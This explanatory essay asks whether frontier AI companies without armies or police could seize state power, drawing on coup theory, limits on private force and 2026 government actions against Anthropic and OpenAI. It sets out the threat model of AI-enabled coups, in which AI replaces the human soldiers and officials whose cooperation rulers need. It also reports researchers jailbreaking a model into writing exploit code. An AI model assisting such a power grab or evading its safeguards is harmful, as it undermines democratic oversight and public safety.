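# Coercive force and frontier AI companies: could a firm without soldiers or police seize power?

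## What is coercive force, and why does it matter whether an AI company has any?

Coercive force is the organised ability to injure, kill, detain or physically stop people. An army has it even in barracks, because the threat of force counts as well as its use. Police forces, prison services and armed gangs have it too. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, develop the most capable general AI models. They have money, computing power, data and many users, but no army, police or prisons. Whether such a firm, or the few people who run it, could still overpower a state depends largely on what force does for those who hold it, and on whether anything else could do the same.

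Coercion is a wider term. It means getting someone to act, or not to act, by threatening harm, which need not be physical. A lender who threatens to call in a loan is coercing the borrower. Force can also work without coercion, as when two guards carry a man out of a building without needing him to decide anything. Coercion depends on the victim's choice, so it fails against someone who would rather take the harm. The person making the threat can then still use force if they have guards, but may otherwise have no options left.

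A power grab is the illegitimate taking of control over a state by a person or small group. The best-known kind is the coup, in which soldiers or other powerful insiders use or threaten force to replace a government. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to a count cited in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes two types. In a military coup, senior officers send units to take important buildings, intimidate likely opponents and announce over the radio that they now govern. In an executive coup, a lawful head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check the leader's power. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy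 for decades but which most observers called authoritarian by 2020. An executive coup can go a long way without soldiers, but the leader may eventually need people willing to use force against protesters.

### The state's monopoly and the disarmed rich

Discussions of coercive force usually start with *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber defined the state by its distinctive means, because he thought no one could define it by its aims. A state is a community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Criminals also use force, but this doesn't end the monopoly, because hardly anyone accepts that they have a right to use it. Weber adds that other institutions and individuals may use force only as far as the state permits. A security guard's right to restrain a thief, for example, is delegated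 by the state, which can take it back. A company with fifty guards whom nobody could disarm would therefore be a minor rival to the state, even though a company with a thousand licensed guards is not.

Weber presents this as a modern arrangement. In earlier times, many kinds of groups, beginning with the kin group, routinely used violence, and some trading companies, including the East India Company, had armies. The rich also had armed men, and what became of them is the central subject of *Oligarchy* (2011), by the political scientist Jeffrey Winters. Winters defines oligarchs as people with enough wealth to defend their own fortunes with it, and he classifies them by whether they rule alone or together and whether they carry arms themselves. In medieval Europe they built castles and kept private armies, partly against peasants and partly against each other. The Roman republic carefully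 regulated its wealthiest citizens' use of coercion, and it broke down when men like Julius Caesar gained personal command of the legions.

In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), Winters describes the modern settlement as an exchange. The claims of the rich had been only as strong as the armed men who defended them. The state turned those claims into property rights that courts and police enforce for everyone, and in return the rich disarmed and submitted to the same law. Winters calls this "the single most important transformation in the history of oligarchy". Since then the rich have mainly had to defend their income against taxation, and they hire lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to do it.

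Rich people without armed force can still influence policy a great deal. When the top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, many of the richest stopped filing returns. In 1921 people with incomes above a million dollars filed at a tenth of the 1916 rate, though that was also a recession year, so not every missing return was a protest. Congress cut their taxes three times by 1926, and they began to file again. They had real power over tax policy without using force, but they exercised it through a government that remained in place. Winters holds to that view in his later book, *The Blind Spot*, from which Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret* takes the line that the rich "dominate us not despite democracy but through it".

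An AI company is part of the same settlement. Its data centres belong to it because a court would say so and police would remove anyone who tried to take them. But Winters notes that wealthy people re-arm, or hire militias, where states fail to protect property. *Oligarchy in the U.S.A* uses the word oligarch only for people, never for corporations, so his account fits an AI company's owners and leaders better than the company itself. In *Billionaires Oligarchy within*, the reviewer for La Vie des idées objects that Winters often assumes rulers fought to protect wealth when they may have gathered wealth in order to fight, and that he has no theory of when one type of oligarchy gives way to another. The lack of such a theory limits how much his account can help here, because the question about AI companies is whether disarmed wealth could become armed again.

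### How coups work

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", in the definition reproduced by Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Officers do not want to fight their own army, and they very much do not want to be on the losing side, so they try to guess which side everyone else will back and join it. Singh rejects the common views that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side. He gathered 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and spent 300 hours interviewing participants.

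A simplified calculation, which is not Singh's, shows why personal opinion can count for so little. Suppose an officer gains S from ending up on the winning side instead of the losing one, gets an extra b from backing a government the officer likes, and puts the coup's chance of success at p. Backing the coup is worth pS, and backing the government is worth (1 − p)S + b, so the officer joins the coup when p is greater than 1/2 + b/(2S). If b is 1 and S is 2, the officer joins only if the coup seems more than 75 per cent likely to succeed. If losing means a firing squad and S is 20, that threshold falls to 52.5 per cent. As the stakes rise, the decision depends more on what the officer expects other people to do.

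This explains some odd features of coups. Plotters rush to the radio station, and sensible ones spend little of the broadcast on their grievances and much of it claiming that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to the reviewer at Australian Outlook. Generals succeed more often than captains because other officers are more likely to believe a general who claims to control the army. Even a minority can win. Davidson gives the example of a plotter with a tenth of the army who storms the right buildings and frightens the key commanders into silence. Most of the remaining soldiers may prefer the old government, but they do not know that the others do too, and asking is dangerous.

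It also explains how a stronger side can lose. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the story that large numbers of officers and soldiers were deserting the plot. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and called off the attack on the parliament. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

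The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the core of this argument but disputes the rest. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the data leave out everything before 1950. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and for some hours undecided officers seemed to be leaning their way. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down. Officers who thought him divine could no longer support the rebels, whatever the odds looked like. In the terms of the calculation above, b had become enormous, and everyone knew this was true for everyone else. Turkey in 2016 poses a different problem for Singh, because the rebels seized a television station and it did not help. Crowds surrounded their tanks and all the main opposition parties denounced them.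 Orbach seems right that belief and civilians matter more than Singh allows, but neither objection supports the idea that firepower decides whether a coup succeeds.

In the working paper *When Coups Win*, the economist Francesco Capozza warns that a coup success rate near one half reflects plotters' appetite for risk more than the strength of governments, because plotters act as soon as the odds justify the risk of execution. Capozza finds that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often. This is poor evidence that weapons are useless, because weakly armed plotters may just wait for better odds.

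### Why obedience is the scarce part

Someone plotting to seize power in a modern country rarely lacks weapons, since the military has plenty, but does lack people who will use them on the plotter's orders. Davidson knows of no case in which a firm that builds fighter aircraft used them to take over a country, and he gives two reasons. Several firms supply the aircraft and would have to collude, and the aircraft need crews, who come from an air force that has trained them and taught them to respect the law.

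Anyone who seizes power by force still needs people to obey after the fighting ends. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, argued in *Social Power and Political Freedom* that every ruler depends on the cooperation of subjects and paid helpers, and weakens roughly in proportion to how much of it they withdraw. Hannah Arendt made a similar claim in *On Violence*, in a passage that Roger Berkowitz discusses in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). She wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone, because even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. The Forethought researchers likewise argue that even dictators rely on others, since armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians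 after large parts of society stopped cooperating.

Coups almost never happen in established democracies, and the Forethought researchers think this is because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An AI company without an army therefore lacks both weapons and people prepared to use them against the government. Money goes some way towards solving the lack of weapons, but it is much less clear that it can secure the people.

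### Five jobs that force does

In taking and keeping power, force does at least five different things.

1. It seizes places and people. Somebody has to walk into the ministry, the broadcasting house and the president's residence. The Turkish rebels of 2016 got their television station but missed President Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's phone.

2. It holds what it has seized. A detained minister needs guards for as long as the detention lasts. The Tokyo rebels took their ground on the first day and had lost it by the fourth, as their own soldiers deserted.

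3. It punishes refusal. Sharp thought a regime was near its end once people could keep up their refusal in the face of punishment. A ruler who wants to avoid that has to be able to dismiss, arrest and jail those who refuse, and to go on doing it.

4. It protects the person who holds it, above all from arrest. This is what castles were for. An AI company's executives and data centres have addresses, and the police can visit them.

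5. It makes threats believed. Many coups shed no blood, because nobody doubts that the soldiers would fire. The Moscow plotters had the soldiers and lost because they doubted it themselves.

Any possible substitute for force, such as a cyberattack, large sums of money or the power to cut off a service that others need, has to do these five jobs or make them unnecessary. Each substitute needs checking against all five, because it could do one very well and another not at all.

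### Whether the lack will last

On one view, a government can always stop a company that has no coercive force. In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that a firm whose AI came to rival the military would have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy it or remove its chief executive (quoted in Gruber, 2026). The journalist Nilay Patel called this a case for fascism, objecting to what the government would do but leaving open whether it could. Thompson argues mostly about the government's motive and takes its ability to act for granted.

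On the other view, that ability is in doubt. The Forethought researchers argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose consent every earlier ruler needed, and they call such a power grab an AI-enabled coup. Arendt allowed robot soldiers as the one exception to her rule about violence. Berkowitz replies that machines still need people to build and maintain them, but he concedes that a programmer will find this work easier to justify than a secret policeman finds his. Such forecasts have failed before. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) repeated one that human soldiers had only "a very few years" left. Davidson himself calls a coup by a company the more speculative case, because there is so little in history to compare it with.

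## What force can AI companies lawfully field today?

Frontier AI companies already employ people to physically stop other people, namely bodyguards for their executives and guards for their offices and data centres. More is known about the bodyguards, because US-listed companies must report what they spend on protecting top executives, while no similar rule covers site guards.

### Bodyguards, gate guards and the national totals

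The figures below come from company filings. Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, reports the 2025 figures, and Fortune (2025) reports the 2024 figures.

| Company | Person protected | Year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2025 | about $22.5 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | Sundar Pichai | 2024 | $6.8 million |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | 2024 | $3.5 million |
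| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 2025 | $2.75 million |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | 2024 | $1.6 million |
| Apple | Tim Cook | 2024 | $1.4 million |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | 2025 | $1.29 million |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy | 2024 | $1.1 million |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | 2024 | $0.5 million |

The Tesla figure probably understates Musk's protection. Tesla paid $2.4 million in 2023 to a security company that Musk owns, according to Fortune, and Benzinga put his security bill at $4.8 million in May 2026. Companies outside AI also spend millions on security. The investment firm Blackstone spent nearly $13.5 million in 2025, according to *Early Look* (Yu, 2026), a survey of executive security at large American companies.

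The money pays for few guards. Fast Company Middle East counted a little over $45 million spent by ten big technology firms on protecting their leaders, apparently in 2024. If a bodyguard costs $200,000 a year, including travel and insurance, all ten firms together could afford about 225, while San Francisco's police department has well over a thousand officers. The $200,000 is a guess, but the answer doesn't depend much on it. At the same rate, Anthropic could afford 13 bodyguards for Dario Amodei, enough to fill about three posts day and night, since each post takes four or five people.

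Offices and data centres need more guards, and large companies usually hire them from contractors. Google describes six layers of security at its data centres, from the boundary fence to the room where staff destroy old disks. The biggest contractor, Allied Universal, has roughly 800,000 employees worldwide, more than the armed forces of all but a handful of countries. But a client pays only for guards at its own sites and has no say over the rest of the workforce.

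The United States has about 1.2 million private guards, some 800,000 police officers and detectives, and 1.3 million people on active military duty. Guards outnumber police, but half of the guards earned less than $20 an hour in 2024, they work for many unconnected clients, and most carry no gun. No reliable national figure exists for how many are armed, since states issue armed permits under their own rules and no federal agency adds them up. A plotter trying to turn guards against the government would also face the coordination problem that Singh found among army officers, and these guards have no common commander.

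AI companies are also hiring people who watch for threats. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes recruitment from American intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA in OpenAI's case. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, describes a system that Anthropic is reportedly developing to track anti-AI activism. Good warning makes a small guard force more useful, but somebody still has to stop the person posing the threat, and that usually means calling the police.

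### What American law allows

A private guard in the United States has mostly the same powers as any other citizen. Guards may use reasonable force to defend themselves or someone else. They may tell a trespasser to leave on the owner's behalf, and use moderate force if the trespasser refuses. In most states they may hold someone who has committed a serious crime until the police arrive. They can't carry out a search warrant, and they take a bigger legal risk than a police officer when they detain someone, because in many states a citizen who makes an arrest is liable if no crime took place, however reasonable the mistake. Killing someone merely to protect property is illegal almost everywhere, with Texas a partial exception.

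Most states also require security guards to have a licence. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, guards must pass a background check, take a course on their powers of arrest and register with the state. They need a separate permit to carry a gun on duty, and the state can withdraw either the registration or the permit.

State laws restrict who may organise as a military force, though licensing does not limit how many guards a company may hire. The Supreme Court upheld one such law in Presser v. Illinois (1886). Herman Presser belonged to the Lehr und Wehr Verein, a German workers' club in Chicago that had incorporated under Illinois law and listed military exercises among its purposes. In 1879 he led about 400 armed members through the streets. A court fined him $10 because Illinois allowed only the regular militia and federal troops to organise or parade as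 a military company without the governor's permission. Presser argued that the Constitution protected his right to bear arms in this way, but the Supreme Court held that states may control military organisation and drill.

Part of the reasoning in Presser is now out of date. In 1886 the Court thought that the Second Amendment restrained only the federal government, but in 2010 it decided that the amendment also applies to the states. The result in Presser still stands. In District of Columbia v. Heller (2008), which recognised an individual right to own a gun, the Court noted that the Second Amendment does not prevent bans on private paramilitary organisations. More than half the states have such a ban, and many forbid people to train others in weapons for use in civil disorder. Prosecutors seldom use these laws, so courts have had few chances to decide how large or well drilled a corporate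 guard force must be before it becomes a private army.

Federal law restricts the weapons a company can own. Private owners can't acquire a machine gun unless it was lawfully registered before May 1986 or they hold it under the authority of a federal or state government. Grenades and rockets need federal registration, and possessing an anti-aircraft missile without government authority is a serious crime. Congress banned armed civilian drones in 2018, except where the Federal Aviation Administration permits them. The penalty of up to $25,000 per violation is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but anyone who attacked a person with such a drone would also face charges for assault or murder. The law also limits how a company can defend itself against drones. It treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down without authority may be committing a crime.

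Under current law, a rich company could probably hire several thousand licensed guards and, in most states, arm many of them with pistols and semi-automatic rifles. It could not train them as infantry or give them the weapons they would need to fight infantry.

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is stricter. Guards need a licence from the government's Security Industry Authority, and in practice they do not carry guns. The Public Order Act 1936 makes it a crime to organise or train people to usurp the functions of the police or the armed forces. In China, the police license guard companies. Government rules issued in 2009 require the state to own at least 51 per cent of any company that supplies armed guards. They also forbid guards to search or detain people. A Chinese AI company can therefore hire plenty of unarmed guards, but it has to hire armed ones from a state-controlled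 business.

### Company police, nuclear guards and Musk's deputies

Private employees in the United States can have more power and heavier weapons than this when a government lends them some of its authority. This is delegated force, and the government can take it back.

Railways have the oldest form of company police still in wide use. Companies such as Union Pacific and BNSF employ their own police officers, who can make arrests. A state commissions each officer, and a federal statute lets that officer enforce the law in other states where the railway owns property, to protect its passengers, staff and cargo. North Carolina's attorney general can commission company police for other businesses, with the arrest powers of city police on the property they guard. Pennsylvania eventually abolished a much more notorious version, the Coal and Iron Police, but the North Carolina law is still in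 force. A data-centre operator there could probably get such officers through a contractor, although no frontier AI company appears to have tried.

The private guards with the heaviest weapons are those at nuclear power plants. Their job is to hold off a trained and armed group of attackers, and they rehearse against mock attackers at least every three years. In 2005 Congress let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, authorise them to carry weapons that other laws would deny them, including machine guns. The commission's detailed rule took effect in 2023. A plant has to apply, explain why it needs the weapons and put its guards through federal background checks. An AI company that buys electricity from a nuclear plant does not gain control of its guards. Microsoft has a contract for power from a reactor at Three Mile Island, but the guards there answer to the plant's operator,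 Constellation. Congress could pass a similar law for large data centres if it came to think that losing one would be comparably dangerous.

The case closest to the AI industry is Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office in the Trump administration. He had no Secret Service protection, and his own guards were limited in what they could do in Washington. In February, CNN (2025) reported that the US Marshals Service, a federal police agency, had deputised some of the guards, which gave them certain rights and protections of federal agents.

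Internal records in the U.S. Marshals Service's *Fourth Interim Response to Freedom of Information Act Request No. 2025-USMS-000897* (2026) show how Elon Musk's private guards came to be deputised. On 7 February Richard Kelly, a senior official, wrote to the acting deputy attorney general to request two years of special deputation, citing "significant and credible threats". The deputation would be valid only for protecting the head of DOGE, and the guards would carry firearms and travel with Musk in the United States and abroad. On 13 February Kelly exempted some of them from two of the agency's own requirements, basic police training and a year's experience at an agency with general powers of arrest. Senate staff wrote the following week to ask what precedent there was for deputising private guards. Anthony Fauci, the government's former infectious disease adviser, with whom Musk was compared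 in the press, also had deputised guards, but they already worked for a government inspector general.

The guards never had general powers of arrest, according to Hoodline's *Marshals Waived Training Rules to Deputize Musk's Bodyguards* (2026). Hoodline also reports that it was still unclear in April 2026 whether anyone had formally revoked the deputations after DOGE closed in November 2025. Hoodline is a local news site that uses AI assistance, so it is weak evidence on that point. Formal revocation may not matter much, because the powers applied only while the guards protected the head of DOGE, a job that no longer exists. Any unrevoked deputations will expire in early 2027, at the end of their two-year term.

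The same records include a press account of a more effective use of borrowed force. In early February 2025, DOGE staff demanded entry to the headquarters of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Employees tried to keep them out of some areas, but the DOGE staff threatened to call federal marshals, according to a Senate aide, and eventually got in. If this account is right, the DOGE staff didn't need armed men of their own, because the employees believed that marshals might come.

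### Starbase

Starbase is a small Texas city that grew up around the launch site of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026. Its residents voted 212 to 6 in May 2025 to become a city, and most of the voters worked for SpaceX, Fortune reported. All three of the first elected officials had also worked for the company. Like any other Texas city, Starbase could lawfully have its own police.

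SpaceX's city, Starbase, first hired off-duty sheriff's deputies, who could not provide cover around the clock, and in August 2025 it agreed with Cameron County that eight new deputies would patrol the city (KRGV, 2025, *Cameron County sheriff's deputies to patrol city of Starbase*). The five-year, $3.5 million contract fell through, and in February 2026 the city commission voted to create a police department (Çelebi, 2026, *Starbase approves new municipal police force to protect SpaceX assets*). The same month, the city administrator proposed a municipal court, with the mayor as judge until the city appointed one (O'Kane, 2026, *SpaceX's Starbase city is getting its own court*).

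By September 2026 Starbase's police department had a chief, Glenn Bennett, and was trying to recruit six officers and two sergeants. They are to patrol in Tesla Cybertrucks. Police1's *Starbase, home to SpaceX, launches hiring for new police department* (2026) says that patrols would start only once the department had enough staff and equipment and the Texas Commission on Law Enforcement had approved it. One understandable reason it gives for wanting police is that people kept turning up to see Musk.

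Eight officers for about 500 residents are a small force, and by law they will serve the city rather than SpaceX. Texas will license them and can revoke their licences. But the city and the company are closely tied. SpaceX's employees and their families elect the people who hire the police chief, and the City of Starbase's job description for the chief includes protecting the spaceport and "high-value technology assets". It is hard to say how the eight officers would behave in a dispute between SpaceX and Texas, because the state could take away their licences but most of their neighbours would work for SpaceX.

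### What the guards can stop

Recent attacks and threats give some idea of how well this force protects the people who pay for it. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Federal prosecutors say he carried a document that advocated killing AI executives and listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty. Days later another man followed an employee into Anthropic's San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". In August a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Dario Amodei in his sights. Anthropic banned the account and told the police, and the man later said he had been joking.

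Lin reports all of these, along with an estimate by Liferaft, a security firm, that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. Liferaft sells protection against such threats, so its estimate should be treated with some caution, but the report of the attack on Altman's home does not depend on it. Guards can help in cases like these by locking a door, noticing a stranger or getting an executive out of a building, but they could not investigate the Claude user or put anyone on trial. For that, the companies relied on the same public authorities that might one day act against them.

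Guards offer very little protection against those authorities. If federal agents arrived with a valid warrant for a chief executive, a guard who blocked them would be committing a crime, and so would an executive who ordered it. Most guards also work for a contractor that needs its state licence to stay in business. Guards with handguns or rifles could still refuse to move, but the government could keep sending more people, and the company's lawyers would probably delay the agents for longer than its guards could.

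The guards offer no protection against an army. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business that hosts many AI systems, including Anthropic's. Kahn (2026) counts three data centres struck by drones or missiles, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. AWS, in a statement carried by Fortune (2026), reported two direct hits in the UAE and damage to the Bahrain site from a drone that landed nearby. AWS's account is probably more reliable because the company has direct knowledge of its buildings.

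AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. It divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, which also cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, for the view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of such size. Banks and payment systems suffered outages. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

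The damage has lasted. In September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then, using backups or data they could still reach. The company as a whole was hardly in danger, since it has data centres on several continents and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. Spreading out data centres protects a company without weapons, but it works less well for one whose most advanced model depends on one or two very large sites.

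Amazon could not have bought much better armed protection either. No ordinary guard licence covers air defence, and even American nuclear plants, which have machine guns, are not required to withstand an attack by a foreign government, because regulators leave that to the armed forces. Drones got through even the UAE's modern missile defences. The country is now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

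## What happens when a government uses its power against an AI company?

American law does not require an AI company to get a licence before it releases a model, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly declined to create such a requirement. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for the most powerful models. The administration has not published the framework behind this system, so outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

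Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) traces the system largely to two events in June 2026. Without using soldiers or police, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI then held back a new model because officials asked it to.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.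 Their report reached the government.

The two sides disagree about what came next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts without choosing between them. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and, according to a person close to Anthropic, approved it.

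At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for all its customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disputed the reasons for the order, called it a misunderstanding and said it would comply.

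Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can do this without public notice or a hearing. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, and that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. According to an export-control expert cited in the article, the department had never before used this power, which Congress gave it in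 2018.

The legal case for the order was shaky. People who use Claude send text to a server and get text back, without ever receiving the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules and said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military-intelligence users from a list of countries, whereas his order covered foreigners in general. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the authority plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House of Representatives had thought a new law necessary to bring remote access under export controls.

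Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. A lawsuit would probably have taken months, and the 2018 law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. In a letter dated 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) questioned the department about its new use of export law.

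On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The order had worked within hours and lasted 18 days.

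Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the concessions the company made to redeploy the model. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier works in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, so not all of it resulted from the order. But Anthropic changed a product it still believed was safe, on the government's timetable.

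### A request to OpenAI

While the Anthropic dispute was still going on, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, although Sam Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

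Government scientists then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request broke. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that no permission was necessary and that companies decide when to release their models.

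Conner thinks the order against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other company. This fits the timing, since OpenAI agreed to the White House offices' request less than two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best products overnight. But OpenAI had been showing its plans to officials since before the order, so it might have agreed anyway. The request may in one way be a stronger form of control than the order, because the White House offices cited no law and left OpenAI with nothing to challenge in court. Lutnick had to cite a law for the order, so lawyers could dispute its legal basis.

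### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused a demand from the same government. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence from the later court opinion.

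Hegseth had threatened to end the contract and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. He had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government orders needed for national defence. Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act can bring a year in prison, but no court had decided whether the Act could make a company remove its own limits on an AI model. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because the label implied that Claude was dangerous and using the Act implied that it was essential. The government chose to apply the label rather than use the Act.

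On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the changeover. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. That could have cut it off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power. The formal decision in March was much narrower. It required the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Meanwhile, OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for classified systems.

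The Pentagon had applied the supply chain risk label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended one designation in March and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The judges postponed the ruling's effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s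 supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth punished Anthropic but did not get what he asked for, and the company could withstand the punishment. By September it was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, and a $200 million contract is about 0.01 per cent of that. The government could have gone further, but it had less reason to because OpenAI was willing to supply the Pentagon.

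### Ant Group and Yukos

Governments with fewer legal limits have gone much further against rich companies. Jack Ma founded Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment service Alipay and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. On 24 October 2020, in a speech in Shanghai, he accused China's banks of a pawnshop mentality and criticised its financial regulators. Ant was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest initial public offering ever. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start.

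Ma made no public appearance until late January 2021. That April, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) and got Ant to agree to restructure as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, reducing his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 per cent. The regulators had a serious complaint as well as a political one, because Ant kept on its own books only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged and left most of the risk with banks. Ma did not resist publicly, and prosecutors never charged him. In February 2025 he sat in the front row at a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders.

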